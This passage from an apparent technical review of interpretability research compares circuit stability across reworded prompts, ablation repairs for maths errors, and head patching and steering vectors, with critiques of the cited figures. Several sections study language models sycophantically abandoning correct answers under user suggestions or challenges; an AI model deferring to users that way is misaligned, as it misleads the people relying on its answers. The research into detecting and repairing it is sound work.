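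The negative score could occur even if the borrowed circuit had no effect. Every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", so a circuit that did nothing would produce that prompt's own score. That score should be negative because the corrupted prompt calls for a plural verb, but Wu and colleagues do not report it. If it is about −0.22, the borrowed circuit had no effect. Only a result clearly below the corrupted prompt's score would show that the patch had the opposite effect.

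The reverse transfer worked well. On the prompt about senators, the full model scored 0.353, and the circuit from the prompt about teachers scored 0.257. If the corrupted prompt scores zero or less, as it should, recovery is at least 0.257 / 0.353, or 73 percent. Yet the two circuits, with 712 and 754 edges, had a Jaccard index of only 0.126, which means they share 164 edges, compared with about 17 for random sets of the same sizes. At least for this pair of prompts, a circuit can recover most of the full model's score on a prompt while sharing less than a quarter of its edges with that prompt's own circuit.

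### Sparse models and the case against general circuits

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero would use one circuit for all templates. Earlier work on such models had found that their circuits were smaller, which could happen if sparsity forced the model to merge the circuits for different templates.

The models handle Python code, and the tasks were closing a string with the matching quotation mark and telling "else" from "elif". A sparse model and an ordinary one with similar performance had average Jaccard indices across templates of 0.31 and 0.37, respectively, on the quotation mark task, and both had 0.39 on the other. So the sparse model's circuits were no more alike across templates than the ordinary model's. Overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did overlap between circuits for different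 tasks, as one would expect if each remaining component was used for more tasks. Still, these indices are far from zero. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.39 means that they share more than half their edges.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates. But their own thirty templates for subject-verb agreement (fifteen pairs) formed two main groups in GPT-2 small. If most new templates joined an existing group, a handful of circuits would cover the task, however many templates there were.

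Their practical warning that an intervention may not work on templates the researcher hasn't tried is sounder. They suggest using the overlap between templates' circuits to judge how far to trust an intervention. This may work, but they tested transfer between only one pair of prompts, and the results in one direction were very different from those in the other.

### When resampling matters more than rewording

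Wu and colleagues cite work that first appeared in 2025 for the claim that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically. In the published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) report results that suggest otherwise. The average Jaccard index was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts but 0.561 when they only resampled them.

They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled with the bootstrap, which draws examples at random from the original set and allows repeats, so each new set omits about 37 percent of the originals. The comparison is not quite fair because they did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so the averages cover different tasks.

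The two studies can both be right, because Wu and colleagues find a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues average the edge scores over a whole dataset and extract one circuit. If half the prompts in every dataset rely on one mechanism and half on another, the averaged circuit will look much the same for each dataset, even though it doesn't describe any single prompt well. Variation between prompts is the more serious problem for a repair, because an intervention acts on one prompt at a time.

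Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of interfering with each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When they used a fast approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so part of the apparent disagreement between circuits comes from the measurement method.

The choice of settings can matter even more than the wording. On one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues kept the same prompts but changed how they combined the scores and what they substituted for a removed edge. The two resulting circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086. With circuits this small, one or two borderline edges change the index a lot. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under the bootstrap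 is above 0.8, a standard that most of their own circuits did not meet.

### The same head with different inputs

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied which attention heads matter and what those heads respond to. Their method traces a circuit from a single run and, for each head in the circuit, finds the signals from earlier components that cause the head to attend where it does. A signal is one component's contribution along one direction in the residual stream.

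One test used a task with two names, in fifteen wordings and with the names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording rather than name order. A rewording that leaves one model's circuit intact may therefore change another's.

The split in GPT-2 small does not mean that the model uses separate heads for the two orders. Head 9 of layer 9 copies the right name into the answer in both, but the signals that direct its attention are very different. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal cannot identify the answer when the right name comes first, and there the head relies on more general cues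 about sentence structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.)

They count two circuits as overlapping only if the same edge carries the same direction in both. This standard is stricter than Wu and colleagues' and can make two circuits look very different even when they share most of their heads.

If a model failed because this head copied the name too weakly, strengthening the head's output might help with both name orders, while copying in the signal that marks the second name would help with only one. Franco and colleagues tested neither intervention.

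In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so swapping two names in an English sentence changed the circuit more than translating the sentence into Spanish, French or Portuguese did.

### RESCUE's ablation on reworded problems

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of an intervention. Its method looks for parts of a model that cause a particular kind of mistake in maths problems and switches them off. It searches the rows of the weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks, where each row produces one number in the block's computation. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each have roughly a million such rows.

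The search works in three stages, with the model's weights frozen.

1. Learn which rows to switch off so that corrected solutions become more likely and the model's existing correct solutions stay likely.
2. Let the altered model write four solutions to each problem, score them, and adjust the selection to favour the better ones.
3. Switch rows back on wherever this does not hurt the results.

For each model, Liu and colleagues chose five types of error and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 100 similar problems for each type. After finding the rows, they had Gemini reword all the problems and switched off the same rows again. The table gives accuracy in percent.

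| Model and type of problem | Original, before | Original, after | Reworded, before | Reworded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: misleading premise | 2 | 93 | 28 | 42 |
| Qwen: tracking a changing state | 1 | 91 | 17 | 25 |
| Qwen: average without the lowest value | 4 | 94 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen: total of a shrinking group | 2 | 76 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen: working back from a multiplied increase | 0 | 91 | 0 | 23 |
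| Llama: gap to a cumulative target | 1 | 95 | 25 | 60 |
| Llama: scale conversion | 36 | 92 | 35 | 53 |
| Llama: percentage risk | 6 | 95 | 26 | 92 |
| Llama: unit price and total cost | 31 | 95 | 42 | 94 |
| Llama: fees and change | 24 | 94 | 15 | 75 |

Accuracy on the reworded problems rose in all ten cases, by an average of 15.0 points in Qwen and 46.2 in Llama. The repair partly carries over, but much of it is lost. In Qwen, the net gain equalled 89 percent of the model's errors on the original problems and 17 percent on the reworded ones. In Llama, the figures are 93 and 65 percent. The two models were tested on different types of problem, which may account for the gap between them.

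On the first type in the table, rewording alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 2 to 28 percent, a larger gain than the ablation then added. Some of these errors evidently depended on the phrasing.

Each reworded problem keeps the names, numbers, solution and answer of an original problem. Liu and colleagues had split the originals four to one between training and testing, so about 80 of every 100 reworded problems are versions of training problems. The published accuracies cover all 100. Because the ablation switches off thousands of rows, it could easily fit the particular numbers and answers in those 80 problems, and some of the gain after rewording could come from that. Accuracy on the 20 versions of test problems would be a much better measure of whether the ablation generalises.

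Liu and colleagues ran a strong control on the original wording. For two types of problem per model, they started from ten random selections of the same number of rows and applied the same training. The random selections averaged at most 13.5 percent accuracy, against at least 90 percent for RESCUE's rows. They did not run this control on the reworded problems, where the gains were smaller and chance disturbances could more easily explain part of them.

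When Liu and colleagues ran the search again on reworded problems, accuracy reached 94 to 96 percent in the four cases they tried. For tracking a changing state in Qwen, the rows found with the original wording had raised accuracy only to 25 percent, and the new rows raised it to 95 percent. So there were rows that could repair the reworded problems, but the search on the original wording had not found enough of them.

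Switching off the rows for a single type of error never lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of ordinary maths problems. Switching off rows found on a mixed set of errors raised accuracy from 80 to 84 percent in Qwen and from 73 to 76 percent in Llama.

All these results come from ablation. RESCUE's best-known figure, a rise from 6.0 to 75.5 percent on the mixed errors in Llama, comes from a model in which Liu and colleagues also retrained the weights in the selected rows. Ablation alone reached 69.0 percent. Retraining permanently alters the model, so the retrained model's results are not evidence about inference-time interventions.

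### What circuit stability measures

A Jaccard index depends on the cutoff the researcher uses to decide which edges belong to the circuit. Suppose a model has eight edges, ranked A to H by importance on one prompt. On another prompt the order is C, D, A, B, E, F, G, H. The two circuits have no edges in common if each consists of the top two, but they are identical if each consists of the top four.

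Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by scoring each edge by the average change in performance when it is removed. Sun then compares two sets of scores by their rank correlation, which is 0.81 in this example. A model is circuit stable on a task if the average rank correlation between the subtasks' scores stays above a chosen level for every considered way of dividing the task.

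Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all 64 formed a single connected family, but at 0.6 they split into about five. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different family from sums with the longer number second, and accuracy differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 points. Swapping the numbers is close to a rewording because it doesn't change the sum, so these results suggest that low stability can be a sign of uneven performance. Sun measured correlation and accuracy in the addition study but did not test whether a repair made for one order transfers to the other.

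### What Certified Circuits guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the unstable parts of a circuit and prove that the rest will stay. Their method deletes each discovery example with probability p, runs an existing search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the search includes it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if the search excludes it in more than τ of them. It makes no decision about the other components.

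The guarantee is that, with 99.9 percent confidence, none of the certified decisions would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r discovery examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, r is 9, so a researcher could replace any nine examples, even with reworded ones, without changing the certified decisions. But the language experiments used 100 discovery prompts, and the largest r was 59, so the guarantee never covers rewording all of them. It also applies only to which components the method selects, so intervening on those components could still fail on a new prompt.

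The larger values of r are difficult to interpret. To get values from 42 to 59, Anani and colleagues set p to 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt out of 100 and no prompts in about 37 percent of runs. An edge could then pass the threshold, which is at least 85 percent, only if some empty runs counted in its favour, and the published algorithm has no rule for empty runs. The values of 8 and 9, on the simplest task, do not have this problem.

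The most impressive results are for image models. These include the improvement of up to 56 percent in accuracy and the test of whether a new search on different data finds the same circuit, both of which used photographs. Anani and colleagues tested only one language model, GPT-2 small, on three tasks. They found circuits on ordinary prompts and tested them on prompts with distracting clauses. On the hardest task, the full model got 79 percent right, an ordinary circuit 85 percent and a certified circuit 91 percent. The gap between the two circuits is six answers out of 100, and the researchers picked the best settings using the same test prompts. On the other two tasks, accuracy was already at or near 100 percent, and the main benefit was a smaller circuit.

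### How a repair can transfer despite low overlap

Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share only five. Their Jaccard index is 5 / 195, or 0.026. If those five include the connection through which both circuits affect the output, strengthening it will affect both prompts. The index counts every edge equally, but an intervention usually changes only a few components, and its success depends on what those components do when the prompt is reworded.

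This may be why results on transfer look better than results on overlap. A circuit found on one prompt accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the prompt about senators. Intervening on eight heads that Guo and colleagues found with a synthetic task corrected 43 percent of old-value errors in dialogues. Even high overlap would not guarantee transfer, since a shared head may respond to different signals, as in GPT-2 small.

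RESCUE's data would allow a direct check of whether overlap predicts transfer. For four types of problem, Liu and colleagues have one set of rows from the original wording and another from the rewording. On reworded percentage-risk problems in Llama, the original rows did almost as well as the rows from the rewording (92 versus 96 percent). On reworded problems about tracking a changing state in Qwen, the original rows did far worse (25 versus 95 percent). If overlap predicts transfer, the two sets should overlap much more in the first case than in the second.

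## Tests on new kinds of misleading cue and on retrained models

Changing the cause of a model's error is a harder test than rewording the prompt, which usually leaves the cause the same. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user suggests another one, or because an example in the prompt has a wrong label. If the same attention heads are involved in both errors, an intervention that corrects one may also correct the other.

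Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They added a cue, which is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. They used four kinds:

- a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a prior commitment, which is a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- a distractor fact, which is an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
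- a wrong example, which shows the same question earlier in the prompt with a wrong label.

A flip is a question that the model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the cued option when given the cue. To reverse flips, Gupta and colleagues patched the outputs of selected heads at the last token of the prompt, using a run on the same question without the cue as the reference. Recovery here is the share of flips for which patching restores the correct answer.

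### Eight heads and four kinds of cue

Gupta and colleagues separately patched each head in a band of middle layers and ranked the heads by how many flips they reversed. Patching the top eight together reversed 92 percent of held-out flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69 percent in Gemma-2-9B, pooled over the four kinds of cue. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent.

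The Llama flips were not all held out, because two of every ten also helped to select the heads. This overlap hardly matters. Even if the patch reversed all of those, its success rate on the other eight would still be

(0.92 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.90

In a stricter test, they chose the heads using three kinds of cue and patched them on flips caused by the fourth. The table gives the percentage of flips reversed.

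| Cue left out of the search | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90 | 75 |
| Prior commitment | 98 | 60 |
| Distractor fact | 81 | 69 |
| Wrong example | 93 | 69 |

Random heads reversed 1 to 6 percent of flips on average. Each figure comes from only 32 to 40 flips, so some of the differences between cues may be chance, but the gap between the selected heads and random heads is far too large to be. Llama's top two heads and Gemma's top three were the same whichever cue was left out of the search.

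### What the shared heads may be doing

The model already answers correctly in the run without the cue. If some of the eight heads write the model's chosen answer into the residual stream, restoring their outputs from that run could correct an error whatever its cause. The intervention would then transfer between cues because those heads carry the answer rather than because they process cues.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They compared prompts containing a user's wrong opinion with prompts that contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped. Both changes make the model output a different letter, but after the swap the new letter is correct. Heads that matter in both cases probably retrieve the answer, while heads that matter only with the opinion probably carry the opinion.

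In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion began to affect the last token's activations around layer 12, and the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. A follow-up to the work on cues, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), lists three of the main Llama heads found by Gupta and colleagues, in layers 15, 17 and 18. Judging by layer alone, the shared set seems to include both heads that carry the cue and heads that retrieve the answer. Gupta and colleagues also say their heads may overlap with known answer-selection heads.

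Chen, Ying and colleagues found that switching off a few of the early opinion heads in Llama greatly reduced agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. Unlike patching, this needs no run without the opinion, so it is closer to a usable repair. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

### Where the transfer weakens

In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44 percent of flips, and the top sixteen reversed 58 percent. The effect is evidently spread across more heads in this model, but one larger model is not enough to show a trend with model size.

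The transfer was much weaker on open questions, which have no lettered options. The patch reversed 15.6 percent of 154 flips in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3 to 7.1 percent for random sets. In Llama it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. When Gupta and colleagues kept the options but asked for the text of the answer instead of its letter, the patch reversed 20 percent of flips in Gemma and 15 percent in Llama. Much of the transfer between cues therefore seems specific to choosing a letter.

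Chen, Ying and colleagues repeated their search on open trivia questions, and eight of the top ten early heads were the same as before. The two results are compatible if early heads carry the opinion in both formats and later heads have part of their effect only when the model has to choose a letter.

Gupta and colleagues also tested conversations in which the model gives up a correct answer after the user challenges it. Patching reversed 75 percent of these retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44 percent in Llama. Patching random heads reversed at most 3.4 percent. The Llama result missed the 50 percent threshold the researchers had set in advance. A likely reason is that a challenge such as "Are you sure?" doesn't propose an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that challenges of this kind work through a different set of heads in the same Llama model.

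### A location, an activation and a correction

The tests with new cues show that a location can transfer, but not that activation values can, because every patch used fresh ones. The patches also aren't useful as a correction, because each one requires a run that already gives the right answer.

Switching off attention heads would avoid the extra run, but Gupta and colleagues found that switching off one at a time helped little. In four of five models, switching off the best of 40 to 50 heads reduced cue-following by at most one percentage point more than switching off a random head. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the best head reduced cue-following from 58 to 48 percent, but accuracy without the cue also fell, from 100 to 83 percent. Switching off several heads together might work better.

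Another experiment did store an activation and reuse it, although it reproduced the fault instead of repairing it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B (the model before any assistant training) rarely follows cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between its activations and those of a fine-tuned version at one layer, using multiple-choice questions without cues. When they added this vector to the base model, it followed the cue on 87 percent of 120 new items, compared with 18 percent for a random vector. (Of these items, 45 reused a question from the discovery set with a different cue.)

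The vector's effect depended heavily on the prompts used to compute it. A vector computed in the same way from general prompts pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity of about 0.7) but produced cue-following on only 28 percent of items, so vectors with similar directions can have very different effects.

### Why ignoring the cue is a poor general repair

A more direct fix is to reduce attention to the cue. Gupta and colleagues reweighted attention much as PASTA does, but in every layer and with a factor λ below 1 for the cue's tokens. Setting λ to 1 would change nothing, while setting it to 0 prevents all later tokens from attending to the cue.

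Gemma-2-2b chose a wrong option on 84 percent of questions when the cue "I think the answer is X" pointed to it. It chose that option on 14 percent of questions without the cue, and on 31 percent with both the cue and the intervention at λ = 0.1. The intervention therefore removed about 75 percent of the errors that the cue had added.

But when the cue pointed to the right option, the same setting lowered accuracy from 98 to 67 percent. Accuracy was 57 percent when the model could not attend to the cue, so the intervention removed about 76 percent of the benefit of a correct cue. In a smaller test on Llama, it removed 85 percent of the errors added by misleading cues and 60 percent of the accuracy added by correct ones.

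Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. In Gemma, the intervention prevents at most 53 errors per 100 wrong suggestions and loses 31 correct answers per 100 right ones. If c is the share of suggestions that are right, it breaks even when

53(1 − c) = 31c

which gives c ≈ 0.63. If more than about 63 percent of suggestions are right, the intervention lowers accuracy. The true break-even point is probably lower, because this calculation assumes that the model answers correctly whenever it avoids the cued option. It is only a rough guide, because the wrong and right cues came with different questions.

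Guo and colleagues' routing did not face this problem because the current value was already known. Reducing attention to a cue requires locating it, but locating it does not show whether it is correct. Sometimes the model's own attention can be used to locate the cue. In Gemma-2-2b, blocking attention to the six tokens that one of the shared heads attended to most restored 88 percent of correct answers on open questions, and blocking attention to the exact words of the suggested wrong answer restored 87 percent. So this head located the cue well on open questions, although patching all the shared heads had done little there. It would presumably locate a correct suggestion just as well.

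Retraining can have the same weakness. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* found that consistency training made models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to trust.

### The same heads after retraining

Further training may change what the heads on a stored list do. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. The tuned models began to follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues then patched these models at the eight heads they had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned separately from the same base.

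The patch reversed 54, 69 and 73 percent of flips in three models tuned on different samples, and 37 to 58 percent in five models tuned on 200 examples of code. Patching random heads reversed at most 4 percent. The patch location therefore carried over between models with different tuning, although the patch reversed fewer flips than the 92 percent it reversed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

This is a fairly easy test of retraining, because the tuning took only 50 steps and the question pool included the items used to select the heads. Longer training could make the behaviour depend less on the original heads.

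Some evidence from longer training also suggests that the heads change little. Tulu-3, an open recipe for turning the Llama base model into an assistant, begins with fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. In a model from this stage, Gupta and colleagues replaced the query and output weights of six cue-related heads with the base model's. Cue-following rose only from 80 percent to between 81 and 82 percent. But copying the tuned model's first 12 layers into the base model raised cue-following from 21 to 90 percent. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the information reaching the heads more than the heads' own weights.

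Later training can also change how strong an intervention needs to be. Training for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 ends with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers. Gupta and colleagues measured, before and after this stage, how much a cue raised the probability of the cued option. The increase was larger after RL in 12 of 13 comparisons.

They then multiplied attention to the cue in the final models by 0.85 in Tulu and 0.7 in OLMo, to bring certain heads' attention back to its earlier level. This removed about half of the increase in the cue's effect in Tulu, but in OLMo it reduced the effect to below its earlier level. These estimates are uncertain because the differences between stages are small. Still, an intervention calibrated before RL may be too weak afterwards, and matching the heads' attention is not a reliable way to recalibrate it.

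### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, are more pessimistic about locations found before retraining. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on various tasks and repeatedly searched for each task's circuit. They measured its movement by adding up how much the effect of each connection had changed:

distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|

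Circuits changed even when the models had answered every training example correctly at the start of training. On four tasks in Mistral-7B, the attention parts changed two to three times as much as the feed-forward parts. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that attention circuits for skills are volatile and that feed-forward circuits for facts are more stable. But on a task about choosing pronouns, their figures show the feed-forward parts changing slightly more.

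Some of the movement could also be resampling variance, which appears even when the model stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured this variance separately, but they do not report the distance between two searches on an unchanged model, which would provide a baseline for the movement.

They also tested whether an old circuit helps to choose which weights to train. On arithmetic, training only the 800 weight matrices in the circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones. When the model had to forget hazardous biology facts, the circuit had a small advantage. The model then got 73.6 percent of the biology questions wrong, compared with 71.6 percent after training random matrices. When the model had to forget how to continue a repeated pattern, the figures were 95.5 and 95.2 percent, both so close to the maximum that the task could show little difference between the two choices.

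These experiments do not contradict the results on cue-following heads. A circuit can still contain heads worth patching after retraining, even if it poorly predicts where a model will learn something new. Chen, Chen and colleagues did not test old patches on the retrained models. Their results are best treated as a reason to repeat the search, or at least the test, after retraining.

The type of retraining may matter too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. RL kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than fine-tuning did, measured at the best performance on the new task.

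### Misleading text and missing evidence in medical images

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, studied two errors in models that answer questions about medical images. In one, misleading text overrides what the image shows. In the other, the model gives a diagnosis instead of answering "unknown" when the researchers mask the relevant part of the image. They call the heads involved in the first error "arbitration heads" and those involved in the second "brake heads".

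The repair scales the selected heads' outputs to almost zero, so it needs no second run. Zhu and colleagues chose the heads on 70 percent of the examples and tested them on the rest. They also applied each list of heads to another dataset and to another model. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models resisted misleading text (for arbitration heads) or answered "unknown" (for brake heads).

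| Heads | Model and test set | Own heads | From another dataset | From another model | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | Hulu-Med 4B, VQA-RAD | 30.3 | 30.8 | 18.0 | 3.9 |
| Arbitration | Hulu-Med 4B, SLAKE | 12.1 | 12.4 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| Arbitration | InternVL3.5 4B, VQA-RAD | 14.3 | 13.7 | 12.0 | −2.3 |
| Arbitration | InternVL3.5 4B, SLAKE | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | −9.6 |
| Brake | Hulu-Med 4B, SLAKE | 27.3 | 4.6 | −3.0 | 7.6 |
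| Brake | Hulu-Med 4B, HealMed-VQA | 19.8 | 21.6 | −2.8 | 8.4 |
| Brake | InternVL3.5 4B, SLAKE | 9.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −6.5 |
| Brake | InternVL3.5 4B, HealMed-VQA | 12.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

For arbitration heads, the own-head and random-head columns come from tests with the misleading text just before the question. Zhu and colleagues do not say where they placed it in the transfer tests, so comparisons between these columns and the transfer results are approximate.

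Arbitration heads transferred well between datasets and helped in every test on another model. Brake heads were much less reliable. On SLAKE, Hulu-Med gained less from brake heads found on HealMed-VQA than from random heads. The one large transfer effect, from SLAKE to HealMed-VQA, raised Hulu-Med's rate of "unknown" answers from 78.4 to 100 percent, a rate that a model could also reach by always declining to answer.

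The transfer between models is surprising, given Trott's point about arbitrary head positions. But the two models have the same number of layers and heads, and their language components probably both come from Qwen3-4B. If so, the transfer is better evidence that head locations persist through retraining than that they apply to unrelated models.

On ordinary images, Hulu-Med's accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly also fell, to 96.4 percent without its arbitration heads and to 90.7 percent without its brake heads. These figures are for heads chosen on the same dataset. The transfer results do not include the corresponding losses, so they show that the intended effect carried over but not whether the repair was still worth using.

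Zhu and colleagues write that they kept only examples where misleading text changed a correct answer. The unaltered model should then follow the text every time, but Hulu-Med did so on only 44.6 percent of the VQA-RAD examples when the text came before the question. They must have selected the examples differently from how they describe.

Zhu and colleagues also wrote supporting text that stated the right answer, but they used it to select examples, not to measure side effects. Testing the repair on accurate clinical notes, which can help a model interpret an unclear image, would show whether removing arbitration heads also stops the model from using helpful text.

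## Steering vectors tested on new prompts, datasets and tasks

A steering vector is easy to reuse because applying it to a new input requires only the stored vector, a layer and a strength. Researchers mostly use these vectors to change a model's general behaviour, for example to make it more formal or less inclined to agree with the user. They have tested transfer more broadly in this work than in work on repairing particular errors.

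### Building a vector and measuring its effect

A popular recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from questions with two options. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about impatience, in which the model can have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and stores the residual stream at that letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

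v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation with the impatient answer and a⁻ the activation with the patient one.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first for impatience and the second for choosing B rather than A. Subtracting the patient answer's activation from the impatient answer's might give (2, 3) when the impatient answer is B, and (2, −3) when it is A. Averaging equal numbers of both gives (2, 0), which contains only impatience. If the impatient answer were always B, the vector would be (2, 3) and would mostly push the model towards the letter B. Researchers therefore randomise which letter goes with the behaviour.

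In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steer the model on a new question by adding λv at the layer where they extracted the steering vector v. They test seven values of the strength λ, from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measure m, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They then fit a straight line to m against λ and call its slope steerability.

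For one question, m might be −1, 1 and 3 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, which gives a slope of 2. For another, it might be 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which gives a slope of −0.5. The average slope is 0.75, so the vector works on average but pushes the model the wrong way on the second question. Tan and colleagues call inputs like the second question anti-steerable.

As with recovery, a positive slope doesn't guarantee a different answer, because m can rise and still be below zero.

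### Tan and colleagues' test on 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues ran the first broad test of how well steering vectors generalise. Most of their 40 datasets contain questions that a language model wrote about a model's personality and behaviour. For each dataset, they used 40 percent of the questions to build a vector, 10 percent to choose settings and 50 percent to test it. They did this separately for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

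Steerability varied widely between test questions, even though they came from the same dataset as the discovery examples. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the test questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Randomising which letter marks the desired answer keeps the letter out of the vector, but steering may still work better when that answer has a particular letter. It worked better with B on one dataset about accepting correction and with A on one about self-awareness. Many datasets had a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

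Tan and colleagues then added an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A vector built without such an instruction might then have to work on a prompt containing an instruction to do the opposite.

Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions were usually easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Average steerability fell under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. Rank correlation does not measure this drop, because it would still be 1 if every slope fell by half.

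A better measure compares the old vector with one built for the new prompts:

relative steerability = slope of the old vector / slope of the new vector

Both slopes are measured on the new prompts, so a value of 0.5 means that the old vector has half the effect of the new one on the same prompts. The loss therefore comes from the vector, not from the prompts being harder to steer.

Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between relative steerability and the difference in average m was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. Tan and colleagues still consider the relationship a problem, because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

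They also found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The evidence for this is limited, because they tested only two models and measured only choices between two options.

### Warning signs in the discovery examples

Braun looked for signs in the discovery examples that a vector would be unreliable. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 held-out questions to test it.

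One sign is disagreement between the discovery examples. Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between the final vector and the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻. In the two-number example, the similarity between (2, 3) and (2, 0) is 2/√13, or about 0.55. If impatience contributed only 0.2 instead of 2, the differences would be (0.2, 3) and (0.2, −3), and the similarity would be about 0.07. The average would still point exactly towards impatience, but the low agreement would show that impatience contributed much less to each difference than the letter did.

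Steering was more reliable on datasets with higher agreement and on those where a⁺ and a⁻ were better separated along the vector. To measure separation, Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two class averages and compared the distance between those averages with the spread within each class.

Braun illustrates a case where the classes overlap heavily along this line but a linear classifier can separate them well in another direction. A probe could then detect the behaviour reliably even though the steering vector matched it poorly.

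Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. For some datasets, a simpler explanation may be that the behaviour hardly affects the activation at the answer letter.

Both signs are easy to check before steering the model. But Braun tested only whether they predict success on new questions from the same dataset, not transfer to another task.

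Braun tested one change of format by writing the discovery prompts in seven ways, some with extra examples or instructions, and applying the resulting vectors to plain questions. A shorter paper on this work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the vectors from all seven formats had a positive effect on average and none was clearly best, although they often pointed in different directions. With every format, steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions.

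### Vectors from very few examples

A steering vector built from only a few examples keeps more of the quirks of those examples. If the quirks are independent across examples, their average size in the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a vector built from two examples contains about 11 times as much of this noise as one built from 250.

For some tasks, a few examples seem to be enough to build a steering vector. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another, built from two or three requests per tool. Each vector is the average activation for the new tool minus the average for the old one. The experiments used a steering strength of 0.7 on most lists of tools but 1.0 on a list of five.

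Steering at the last layer could change only the first token of the tool's name. It could not switch a weather request to a tool called get_news, because the model was already going to start the name with "get". Li and Li point out that tests of steering in tool-using models have mostly covered yes-or-no decisions or swaps between two tools, which are easier than choosing among many.

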